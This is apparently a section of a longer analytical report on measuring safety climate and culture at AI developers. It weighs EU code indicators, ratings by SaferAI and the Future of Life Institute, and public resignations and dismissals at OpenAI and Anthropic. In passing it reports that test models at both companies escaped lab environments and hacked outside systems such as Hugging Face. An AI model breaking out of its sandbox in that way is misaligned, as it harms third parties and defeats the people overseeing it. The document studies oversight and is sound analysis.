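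### When managers change but assumptions remain

Suppose operators at a chemical plant have long taken for granted that a competent operator fixes small faults without stopping production. New managers start shutting the plant down for faults, even in the busiest weeks, and praise operators who do the same. After a year, nearly everyone agrees in a climate survey that safety comes first. Then one night, with a large order due and no manager on site, an operator notices a fault that no procedure covers.

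Zohar's theory implies that the operator will probably shut the plant down, because staff act on the priorities that managers have shown under pressure. If Guldenmund is right that assumptions underlie what people say in surveys, the operator may well keep it running. The old conviction about competence could still guide what staff do in situations that the managers have never dealt with, and the high climate score would not show this.

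Cooper would expect the gap between score and conduct to close over time, because a year of shutting down for faults should change what operators believe. He would also ask whether one person can safely shut down the plant at night. Bisbey and colleagues would expect slower change, and only if shutdowns kept turning out well.

These predictions follow from the theories, but none of the studies described here tested them against one another. Researchers could do so by finding plants with new managers and equally good climate scores, interviewing the operators to learn where the old assumption survives, and recording how operators respond to faults when nobody is supervising them. If operators shut down for 90 faults out of 100 whether or not the assumption survives, knowing about it adds nothing to the climate score. If they shut down for 90 where the assumption has gone but only 60 where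 it survives, the score misses an important difference between the plants.

The researchers would have to settle the survey questions and write up the interviews before they saw what the operators did. Otherwise a supporter of Zohar could explain away a bad result by saying the survey should have asked about night shifts, and a supporter of Guldenmund could explain away a good one by saying the assumption must have changed after all. The fall-protection study that Cooper cites is similarly ambiguous. It found that perceptions and conduct diverged, but the workers may have approved of the rules and had nowhere to attach a harness.

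## Rules and ratings that assess culture at AI developers, 2024 to 2026

Between 2024 and 2026, while safety researchers were still arguing about what a safety culture is, regulators, academics and campaigners began to assess the culture of AI developers. They applied the word "culture" to staff surveys, training courses, whistleblower policies and the wording of company documents. Some of this material is evidence about climate and some may be evidence about culture, but much of it shows only what a company has written down.

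### A pass mark for culture

Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, proposed that developers of high-risk AI should have to prove to regulators that they keep risks acceptably low, as nuclear companies do. Most of the proof would concern the AI system, but some would concern the organization. A developer might have to provide evidence of its safety culture, or achieve "sufficiently high scores on safety culture assessments conducted by independent parties".

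The proposal is modeled on reviews by the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose expert teams visit nuclear sites to watch people work, read documents, interview and survey staff, and examine past decisions. Such a review could catch a gap like the one investigators found at Snorre A, where staff said that people followed procedures but in practice people often didn't. It would measure much more than climate. A team that questioned people as Schein's consultant did might also uncover some basic assumptions.

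The weak point of the proposal by Wasil and colleagues is the score. They suggest numerical limits for the risks themselves, such as 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons, but no pass mark for culture. No one could derive one from existing research, because climate scores are only loosely related to injuries and researchers have done little to test whether they predict disasters. The proposal relies on a later version of the agency's 1991 definition, which still identifies a safety culture by its result, so two teams could visit the same company and disagree about whether it had one.

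A pass mark would also change what people tell the reviewers. The agency's teams look for possible improvements, which gives staff some reason to be frank. An engineer who has spent a year on a model may be less frank about skipped tests if the answer could stop its release.

### What the EU counts as a healthy risk culture

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code, published in July 2025, as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The page lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta is not on the list, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

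In that chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires signatories to "promote a healthy risk culture". Signatories must also ensure that the people responsible for managing systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most advanced models, take "a reasoned and balanced approach" to them. The rule doesn't define a healthy risk culture, but it gives seven example indicators.

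| Indicator (shortened) | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the company's safety framework to staff | Espoused value | It concerns what leaders say the company values |
| Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk | Artefact or shared perception | An observer could watch meetings, or a survey could ask staff |
| Incentives and independence discourage risk assessors from taking or excusing excessive risks | Artefact | Pay rules and reporting lines are on record |
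| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to, and understand the framework | Shared perception, in part | Only the first element concerns how staff experience the workplace |
| Staff use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on reports | Artefact | The company can count reports and responses |
| The company informs workers of its whistleblower policy every year | Artefact | The policy and the announcement are documents |
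| The company does not retaliate against people who disclose systemic risks | Artefact | Retaliation is conduct, though often hard to prove |

Four of the seven indicators are clearly artefacts, and an inspector could check most of them from records. They are still useful evidence. The indicator on incentives is close to what Zohar thought staff watch for. But managers don't always reward what the pay scheme is meant to reward, which is a good reason to ask staff as well.

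The survey indicator is the only one that clearly depends on asking employees, and only one of its three elements comes close to measuring safety climate. Two of the elements, knowing the reporting channels and understanding the framework, measure knowledge, which a company could improve with an annual email and a short course. The third, being comfortable raising concerns, is closer to climate, but it leaves out what managers do when a concern would delay a release. An employee can be comfortable raising concerns with a manager who listens but still goes ahead with the release.

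Companies don't have to run such a survey. The indicators are only examples, and the list ends in "and/or", so a signatory could rely on the others. The rule also doesn't specify the questions, how many staff must answer, how often to ask or whether to publish the results. A survey counts as a sign of health only if the results are good, so a company that finds its staff are afraid has produced evidence against itself that it could have avoided by not asking.

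With a few changes, the survey could become a proper measure of climate. A developer could ask what managers do when a failed safety test threatens a launch date, and report the answers team by team, along with the level of agreement. The AI Office, the EU body that checks compliance, could then compare the answers with how often staff use reporting channels. Suppose 82% of 1,000 staff say they feel comfortable raising concerns, but the company received only two reports in a year. There may have been little to report, or people may feel comfortable because they have never tried to raise a concern, like the subordinate in Schein's example. An inspector who saw only one of these figures would have no reason to find out which explanation is right.

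### Scoring what companies write

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, scores the frameworks in which twelve AI companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. Each framework is scored from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria. Three criteria concern culture: a strong "tone from the top", a strong risk culture and a strong speak-up culture.

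To score well on risk culture, a framework had to include a commitment to building such a culture, or components such as training, safety drills and continuous updates to the framework. The chipmaker NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%, for promising regular drills and interviews with engineers about early signs of risk. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or lower. On speak-up culture, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 both scored 90%, largely for promising that staff could report breaches anonymously. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework.

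Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks and did not survey staff, so these scores measure espoused values and promised artefacts, not climate or culture. Their conclusion that "risk culture is neglected" therefore goes too far, since they found only that most companies wrote little about it in one document. They acknowledge elsewhere that a company may do more or less than it writes. As an example of doing less, they cite xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without the usual documentation although it had committed to sharing evaluation results.

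xAI's own score for risk culture shows how easily an assessor can mistake any staff survey for evidence of culture. The company received 50%, and the evidence that Stelling and colleagues cite is that it may survey employees for their "views and projections of important future developments in AI". This is a request for forecasts. An employee might predict that AI will do most of xAI's research within two years, which could help the company to prepare for new dangers. But the employee could make the same prediction whether managers delayed releases after failed safety tests or ignored the results, so the answer reveals nothing about the priority of safety. The survey would fit better under the study's separate criteria for identifying unknown risks, and even there it is only something xAI says it may do.

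### Judging climate from outside

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closer to assessing climate. The institute, a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, had seven outside experts grade nine companies in the summer of 2026. One of the index's 37 indicators, "Reporting Culture & Whistleblowing Track Record", covers whether a developer "fosters a climate" in which employees can raise safety concerns without fear and trust that someone will address them. The index uses "culture" in the indicator's name and "climate" in its definition without distinguishing between them.

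The institute looks for six kinds of evidence:

- documented whistleblowing cases
- agreements that forbid staff to disclose information or criticize the company
- signs that leaders welcome or discourage dissent
- outside evidence of psychological safety, meaning that people feel able to speak up without being punished for it
- leaks of safety information
- departures linked to safety

Most of these are artefacts, so outsiders have to guess from them how employees see the company, though the guess can be reasonable. For example, staff who watch their employer pursue a former colleague for criticizing it will probably conclude that criticizing it would be risky for them too.

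A lack of reports is much harder to interpret. The institute found no public record of whistleblowing, retaliation or leaks at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Staff may have nothing to complain about or be too frightened to complain, or journalists may cover these companies less. All three received an F for governance and accountability, but the experts gave one grade for the whole area, without fixed weights for its four indicators. The grades therefore don't show how the experts interpreted the lack of reports, or how much Anthropic's reporting culture contributed to its B.

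Some of the evidence also has little to do with dangers from AI. Google's entry includes a sales employee's complaint about a manager's sexual behaviour towards clients. How a company treats such a complaint may well affect whether engineers dare to report a dangerous model. But if a climate is always a climate for something, as Schneider argued, that treatment does not establish what the company's climate for AI safety is.

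As best practice, the institute asks for at least one anonymized survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that "I can raise safety concerns without fear". Of these assessments, this comes closest to setting a numerical standard for climate. The invented developer with 82% would pass it, no matter how few of its testers felt able to speak up. The statement also covers only half of the indicator's definition, because it leaves out whether anyone addresses the concerns. The result would also depend heavily on who answered. If 400 of 1,000 employees replied and 290 agreed, the company could report 72.5%, although only 29% of its staff had said they could raise concerns without fear.

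So far the standard is hypothetical. The institute lists no staff survey of this kind for any of the nine companies.

The institute's "company survey" is answered by companies, not individual employees. Each company gives one set of official answers to 34 questions, mostly multiple choice. Sixteen concern whistleblowing, for example whether the policy allows anonymous reports and which forms of retaliation it prohibits. Colleagues can work on the answers together, and the institute publishes them. Five companies took part. Their answers are espoused values and descriptions of artefacts, and within-group agreement cannot be measured because each company gives a single set of answers. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the grades rest largely on public policies, research, news reports and company disclosures, with the survey as a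 supplement. The institute acknowledges that its approach "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture".

Ratings seem to depend heavily on which documents an assessor reads. In the SaferAI study, Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 75% for speak-up culture and found no details of a strong one in Google DeepMind's framework. The Future of Life Institute, which scored the quality of whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10, gave xAI 1.0 and Google 5.6, almost as much as Anthropic's 5.7. Google's protections are in its code of conduct and its answers to the institute, not in the framework. xAI promises in its framework to protect staff who report non-compliance, but the institute gave it zero for what looks like the same protection. The two assessments rank xAI and Google in opposite order, so they probably don't both measure how freely people speak up at these companies.

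The index's best evidence about priorities comes from outside this indicator. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to agreed danger limits, in some cases citing what competitors do. In Zohar's terms, these changes are evidence about enacted priority. Outsiders can see the changes, but they can't tell whether staff took them as proof that speed comes first or as a sensible response to rivals who would not pause. Climate surveys before and after the changes could have shown how staff interpreted them.

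### Culture as something to install

Assessments like these may encourage companies to put the listed items in place and call the result a safety culture. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw lessons for AI from disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and warn against treating safety culture as a component. They cite the sociologist Susan Silbey's objection that engineers often treat culture "like an operating system to be installed". They argue that culture affects which safety actions people regard as possible and legitimate, but doesn't carry them out. For example, a junior pilot may feel entitled to overrule a captain, but the decision will stand only if the airline is prepared to accept a delayed flight.

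Kroll and colleagues apply this to the practice of appointing an official critic. In experiments, a devil's advocate has had little effect when the rest of the group knew that the dissent was a formality. Real dissent can fail too. Engineers warned repeatedly that cold weather made the Challenger launch more dangerous, but it went ahead. Those engineers might well have agreed that they could raise safety concerns, so a survey that asked only about that would have missed the problem. Kroll and colleagues argue that a concern makes a difference only if the organization has agreed beforehand to treat it as decisive.

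Their warning applies more to managers who try to build a culture from a checklist than to assessors who use one to look for signs of culture. A practice can be evidence of a good culture even if adopting it wouldn't create one. But the signs become less reliable once companies know what assessors look for. Before the EU's code, a company that reminded its staff every year how to report a danger probably cared whether they did. A signatory may now send the same reminder because the code lists it.

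Kroll and colleagues still recommend that companies act on culture by having critics, provided that the critics have independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and real influence over decisions. An assessor can check whether the first three exist on paper by reading policies and organization charts. Influence is harder to document, and staff who have seen what happened to earlier objections are best placed to report on it.

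### The missing staff surveys

A brief search found no published safety climate survey of an AI developer's staff. Some developers may run one privately, and the EU's code gives its signatories a reason to.

Two published surveys resemble safety surveys but measure something else. One of them, *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025), is a pilot study of people who work in AI. Its questions concern belonging, performance, diversity initiatives and microaggressions, not danger, although the statement "My perspective is valued, even if it is different from others" resembles a question about speaking up. Every statement is worded positively, so a respondent who agrees with everything out of habit describes an ideal workplace.

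In *New Survey* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 51 experts, some of them from leading AI developers, which safety practices they supported. Many practices had overwhelming support, including tests for dangerous capabilities and audits by outsiders. The survey measured the experts' attitudes towards what developers should do, not their perceptions of their own employers.

The gap in the Future of Life Institute's evidence is more informative than a gap left by a brief search. Its team looked for material on each of the nine companies until June 2026, and any company with a flattering result had good reason to send it in. So probably none of the five that answered had published a survey showing that its staff felt safe to speak. A company would probably have kept a worse result private.

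## What staff sentiment can show about an AI developer's culture

Without published climate surveys, people who want to judge an AI developer's culture rely mostly on what its employees say in public. This is weaker evidence than a good survey, because the speakers choose themselves, their subject and their moment. How much anyone can learn about a culture from such a statement depends on five questions:

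1. Does the speaker describe the workplace, or give an opinion about AI risk or policy?
2. Who else holds the view, and in which part of the company?
3. Does it concern what managers do when safety costs time or money?
4. When did the speaker form the view, and what had just happened?
5. What other evidence would reveal the assumptions behind it?

For Zohar, many consistent accounts of the same trade-offs may show a climate, but one insider's account does not, however accurate it is. Guldenmund thinks that researchers have to work out a company's assumptions by means other than a questionnaire, and even a single resignation letter, along with the company's reaction to it, can help them do so.

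### From Leike's departure to "Pacing the Frontier"

Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, compares this statement with later resignations. Leike was describing the workplace, and he ranked safety against another goal, as Zohar's theory calls for. But this was one person's view, and his role made him especially likely to notice when safety lost out. The phrase also doesn't identify any decision in which it did, such as a test that managers cut short to meet a launch date. Someone would have to find several such decisions to show that putting products ahead of safety was OpenAI's enacted priority.

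The statement is now more than two years old, and climate scores may lose much of their value within months, so it is not a reliable description of OpenAI's present climate. It could still serve as an early observation in a study of the company's culture if later evidence showed the same pattern.

By July 2026 Leike worked at Anthropic and was one of 1,171 employees of AI developers who had signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, points out that they are requesting the option to stop later, not calling for a stop now. The letter therefore expresses an opinion about policy, and an engineer could sign it whether they thought their own managers were admirably careful or reckless.

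The letter isn't evidence of a safety climate, however many people signed it. The signers work for several competing companies, and nobody knows how many of their colleagues read the letter and declined to sign. They also include managers, whose conduct a climate survey would ask about. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed publicly, and both companies officially endorsed the letter, which makes it a statement of espoused values.

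The date probably mattered too. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its test models had escaped from a lab environment and hacked another company, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). In response to the letter, OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to government-led work, and Anthropic said it was "glad to see broad agreement". Meta declined to comment.

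The letter's remark that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone is more relevant to culture. Leo Gao of OpenAI adds in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". If people at every developer believe this, it could explain why companies go on building something they fear. But people who put a belief in an open letter are well aware of it, so in Schein's terms it is an espoused belief. A less conscious assumption may lie beneath it, such as that the company does more good at the frontier than it could anywhere else. An agreement among rivals to slow down would help test for such an assumption. A company that had raced only because of its rivals should be glad to slow down with them, whereas one that assumed it belonged at the front would probably look for reasons not to.

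### Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, where he had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was "acting responsibly", and that both were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon's complaint was that the safety work at both companies was inadequate to the pressure it operated under, and that he did not call it fake.

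Much of what Coxon wrote is about the power of the technology and what should happen next, but some of it describes the workplace. He wrote that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press and "express fear privately", and that people at Anthropic "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves".

Coxon's colleagues responded within a day. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. So he shared Coxon's view of the danger, but apparently not of the company's conduct. Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called the account "broadly accurate", according to paddo. Their agreement may go further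 than Hubinger's, but the phrase is too vague to show which of Coxon's perceptions they shared. A journalist could fairly report that several Anthropic researchers agreed with Coxon about the risk, but not that they shared his view of their managers.

The most useful evidence about priorities comes from an interview Coxon gave the next day to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, an Axios report. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". This prediction is based on incentives and may well prove right, but a climate questionnaire asks what people have seen. Even on the day he resigned, Coxon might have given Anthropic a good mark on a question about whether managers hold back a release after a failed safety test.

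Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and had spent most of his three years in the industry at OpenAI. Four months is long enough to learn how people talk about danger, but perhaps not to see how managers handle several releases. Those months were also unusual. Both companies had disclosed over the summer that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained access to real computer systems, and both were preparing to go public, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

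Shortly before Coxon resigned, Anthropic had said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", and it responded to the resignation by referring to its strong safeguards. Amodei went further. Four days after the resignation, PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quoted his argument that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The next day, he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed.

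Guldenmund would be as interested in this reaction as in the resignation. It may come from an assumption that people should argue openly about danger, or from an assumption that Anthropic has to stay at the frontier whatever the danger. In the second case, a chief executive can agree with a critic because agreeing doesn't change the plans for the next model. The blog post by paddo argues for something close to this harsher reading, but the public statements fit both. To tell them apart, an investigator would need to know what happened when employees asked managers to stop a particular training run, and whether any such objection had ever succeeded.

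### Robinson's "broken" culture

In an essay published in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026, David Robinson announced that he had left OpenAI and criticized its culture itself, which he called "broken". He repeated the claim to NPR (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). Robinson had spent three and a half years at the company and had written the safety reports for 12 launches. In The News International's summary (*OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026), his complaint is that OpenAI's sprint from launch to launch leaves too little room for care.

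This is a perception of the workplace, and it concerns safety's priority against speed. Bot Mutiny, a site that tracks AI incidents, also quotes Robinson's explanation in *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", looking for problems and improving its guardrails in response. In his view, this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and the failures are growing as the systems become more capable.

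If Robinson is right, OpenAI holds something close to a basic assumption that it can release a model first and fix it afterwards. A company that has prospered this way for years has had little reason to question the assumption, and Bisbey and colleagues think that assumptions develop this way. "Broken" is a slightly misleading word for such a culture because it suggests that something has changed. On Robinson's account, OpenAI may be working much as it always has, but with systems that can do more damage when they fail. If so, staff could give the same survey answers every year while the danger grew.

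Robinson was only one observer, but he saw many launches, and in Zohar and Hofmann's model employees infer enacted values from exactly this kind of repeated observation. His account therefore deserves more weight than a newcomer's, but it doesn't show whether the engineers who built the products also experienced those launches as a sprint. The essay also appeared at a fraught time for OpenAI. In July, the company's models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI development hub, and two days before the essay appeared, newspapers reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. Bot Mutiny notes that the original news report did not connect Robinson's resignation with the dismissals.

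OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. Robinson could accept this without changing his mind, since he was criticizing the method of improving safeguards after each problem. The company's delay of a model release over safety concerns at about that time, reported in Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026), is stronger evidence in its favour. But this was a single event, and public criticism then gave the company an extra reason to be careful.

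An investigator could test Robinson's account by checking how long the safety tests got in each of the 12 launches and whether a failed test ever changed a launch date. It would be especially useful to compare dangers that OpenAI could fix with an update with dangers that nobody could undo after release. If managers regularly gave the irreversible ones more time, they were not simply taking trial and error for granted.

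### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI said it dismissed the three researchers for violating its protocols for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, responded on 8 October in an open letter to the company's safety oversight groups. They wrote that communications about the firing had made former colleagues "afraid to speak and operate in ways" that had been integral to working at OpenAI "until last week", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

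Of these public claims, this one most resembles a finding about climate, because it describes how a group perceives the consequences of speaking up. But the researchers were reporting the perceptions of people they no longer worked with. Only current employees can say whether they are afraid, and those who are afraid probably won't say so under their own names.

The letter also contains some favourable testimony. According to Chan's (2026) summary in the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the researchers feared for a culture that had encouraged people to speak freely and disagree openly about safety. Five days earlier, Robinson had called the company's culture broken. Both descriptions could be accurate, because people may be free to object to a launch schedule that nobody then changes. If OpenAI had asked its staff in September whether they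 could raise safety concerns, the result might have been even better than the invented 82%, but it would not have reflected Robinson's complaint.

The researchers called this a culture, but anything that can change so much within a week is better described as a climate. It would take longer to find out whether deeper assumptions had changed, or whether the dismissals followed from assumptions that managers already held.

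The two sides disagree about why OpenAI fired the three researchers. Balesni believes it was for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term corporate interests. OpenAI said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said the reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR, an independent evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI did not publicly give any more detail about what the researchers had done.

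By Zohar's theory, the dismissals could affect the climate whichever side is right. Even if the researchers broke a reasonable rule, colleagues who believe the researchers were fired for being candid will be more careful about what they say. Colleagues who know more than the public does may instead think the dismissals were fair and carry on as before. A survey could show which of these happened, but not whether OpenAI was justified.

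To judge that, and the assumptions behind the decision, it would help to know how OpenAI treats similar breaches elsewhere. If a salesperson had given a customer equally sensitive details to win a contract and received only a warning, that would suggest managers object less to leaks than to outside scrutiny. If the salesperson had also been fired, OpenAI's account would look more convincing. Records of how often researchers contacted METR before and after October could show whether their conduct changed, which is better evidence than guesses about how afraid they are.

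### When several accounts add up

Leike, Robinson and the three dismissed researchers all did safety work at OpenAI, and in statements made over more than two years, all five described safety as losing to the company's other interests. This is harder to dismiss than one person's grievance. Even if each statement proves little by itself, it is reasonable to conclude from them together that some of OpenAI's safety staff thought the company put other interests ahead of safety.

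The accounts differ more than they seem to, however. Leike wrote about products and Robinson about the pace of launches, while the researchers' case concerns contact with outsiders. The evidence for a shared climate would be stronger if several people described the same trade-off, such as managers shortening tests to keep a launch date, and if those people included current employees and people outside the safety teams.

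The accounts should also be independent. It would be strong evidence if ten former employees had each told a friend about the same skipped test before any of them spoke in public. Ten people reposting a famous resignation add much less. Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September, compared with 6 million for Leike's statement and about 1 million for the one Mrinank Sharma made on leaving Anthropic in February 2026. These figures measure attention, not how many colleagues had seen what the speaker saw.

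### Who speaks and who stays silent

People who resign in protest probably think worse of their employer than those who stay, so their statements can make a company look worse than a survey of all its staff would. Their departure can also improve the results of the next survey. Suppose 70 of the 100 people in a department say that safety comes before launches, and 30 say the opposite. Fifteen of the 30 resign, and their replacements say that safety comes first because they were told so in their induction course. The share who say that safety comes first rises from 70% to 85%, although no manager has done anything differently.

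Rapid hiring has a similar effect. After three and a half years, Robinson described himself as "among the longest-tenured employees" at OpenAI, so most of his colleagues must have joined after him. Many people at a young, growing company may never have seen managers choose between a safety test and a launch date.

Employees with shares in their company have a financial reason to praise it, especially before a public offering. Coxon left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, and told Mills that he had nothing more to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Giving up those shares makes it more likely that he was sincere, though people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. He still held shares in OpenAI, one of Anthropic's competitors, but he accused both companies, so those shares don't explain much of his criticism.

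Loyalty and fear of reprisal also discourage current employees from criticizing their company, and they affect some kinds of statement more than others. Signing *Pacing the Frontier* probably carried little risk for staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, whose employers endorsed it. A letter that accused named managers of skipping tests would attract far fewer signatures, even if more people privately agreed with it. Staff may also feel pressure to sign a popular letter because everyone else on their team has.

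Safety and product teams may honestly report different things. A safety researcher may remember tests that managers cut short, while a product engineer may remember releases that were delayed for a test. Safety researchers also chose their jobs partly because they worry about AI, so they may want more caution than any employer would offer. Averaging the two teams' ratings can produce a figure that describes neither group, as with the two invented teams whose ratings averaged 2.9. News reports skew the picture further toward criticism because they cover resignations but rarely cover researchers who stay because managers listened.

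These biases in staff sentiment push in both directions, and nobody has measured how large they are at AI developers, so readers cannot correct for them by discounting criticism or praise by a fixed amount.

Reviews that employees post on job sites would add the views of people who never resign in public or sign letters. They might be most useful for following one complaint over time, such as when reviewers from several teams begin to mention shortened tests after the same launch. But reviewers are also self-selected, and most complaints about pay or long hours aren't clearly connected to the dangers of an AI model. A high overall rating would be even less informative because it mostly measures satisfaction.

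### A survey that most staff ignore

A company survey avoids some of these problems, but only if enough people answer. Suppose a developer asks its 1,000 employees whether safety comes first at the company, 400 reply, and 320 of those say yes. The company then announces that 80% of its staff put safety first.

If 400 of a developer's 1,000 employees answer a survey and 320 of them, or 80%, agree with a statement, the share of all staff who agree could be anywhere from 32% to 92%. The low figure assumes that none of the 600 who did not reply agree, and the high figure assumes that all of them do. Without information about those 600 people, the range cannot be narrowed. It is 60 points wide because 60% of staff did not reply, so it would be just as wide at a developer with 100,000 employees and 40,000 replies. When 80% of replies are positive, more than 62.5% of staff must reply before the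 company can be certain that most of its staff agree.

The 600 who didn't respond may have been busy or content, or they may have suspected that the survey wasn't really anonymous. The company could find out more by choosing 60 of them at random and persuading all 60 to answer a neutral outsider. If 30 said yes, agreement among the 600 would be roughly 37% to 63%, with the usual 95% margin of error. The figure for the whole company would then lie between about 54% and 70%, a range of 16 points instead of 60.

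Even with a complete response, some employees would agree that safety comes first only because they had read it on the company's website.

### What a ten-point fall would mean

Now suppose the developer rushes out a model, repeats the survey a month later, and finds that the share of respondents who say safety comes first has fallen from 80% to 70%. If the response rate is still 40%, the true share among all staff lies between 28% and 88%, which overlaps almost completely with the earlier range. The share may have fallen only because different people answered.

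If the company can show, using codes that hide people's names, that the same 400 people replied both times, it should then look at where the change occurred. If 100 of them worked on the rushed release, and agreement in that group fell from 80% to 40% while everyone else stayed at 80%, the company's average would fall by ten points. Managers who saw only the average would think the whole company had become a little more doubtful, when the entire drop came from one group.

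Zohar would say that the climate had worsened, most of all among the people who watched managers put the launch date first. They should not learn much from a single rushed release, so a fall this large suggests that it confirmed what they had already begun to suspect, or that managers had made their priorities unusually plain. He would expect this group to take more shortcuts. To repair the climate, managers would need to delay a later release when a test fails, and keep doing so until staff expect it.

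On Guldenmund's view, the attitudes in the outer layer had changed, but the assumptions beneath them probably had not. The company may have rushed the release because of something its staff had always taken for granted. If so, the culture was no better when the score was 80%, and the lower score may even be more accurate. Guldenmund would want to know why nobody stopped the release. Interviews might show that it had not occurred to anyone to let a competitor launch first.

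If the score then returned to 80% after two careful releases, Zohar would take this as good evidence that staff had learned a new priority, while Guldenmund would still want to know what people would do if a competitor were about to launch. But neither theory supports saying that the company's culture became ten points worse when the score fell.

### Wording that the evidence permits

Writers can avoid most of these mistakes by stating the group, the date and what its members reported. Broader claims need more evidence, and some need a different kind of evidence.

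| Wording | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "Staff in this team reported in March that their manager delays releases after failed safety tests" | Answers from most of the team that agree closely |
| "Of the 40% of staff who answered, 80% said that safety comes first" | The survey result and the response rate |
| "Several former safety employees say that launch dates took precedence over tests" | Independent accounts of the same trade-off, with the speakers' roles and dates |
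| "The company had a good safety climate in March" | A high response rate, questions about conflicts between safety and other goals, and close agreement and good scores in each team that handles serious dangers |
| "Managers have repeatedly put launch dates ahead of safety tests" | Records of several decisions, as well as what staff reported |
| "People here seem to take for granted that they can repair a model after release" | Interviews, observation and past decisions that fit this explanation better than the alternatives |
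| "This company's culture is …" | Findings of this kind from most parts of the company over several years, and a stated standard if the next word is "strong" or "broken" |

None of the public cases supports a sentence that begins "This company's culture is". They do support narrower ones:

- "A safety employee who worked on 12 launches says that OpenAI relies too heavily on fixing problems after they occur."
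- "A researcher who spent four months at Anthropic fears that competition will make it cut corners, but has not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead."
- "Three dismissed researchers say that their former colleagues at OpenAI are now afraid to speak. OpenAI denies that it fired them for speaking out."
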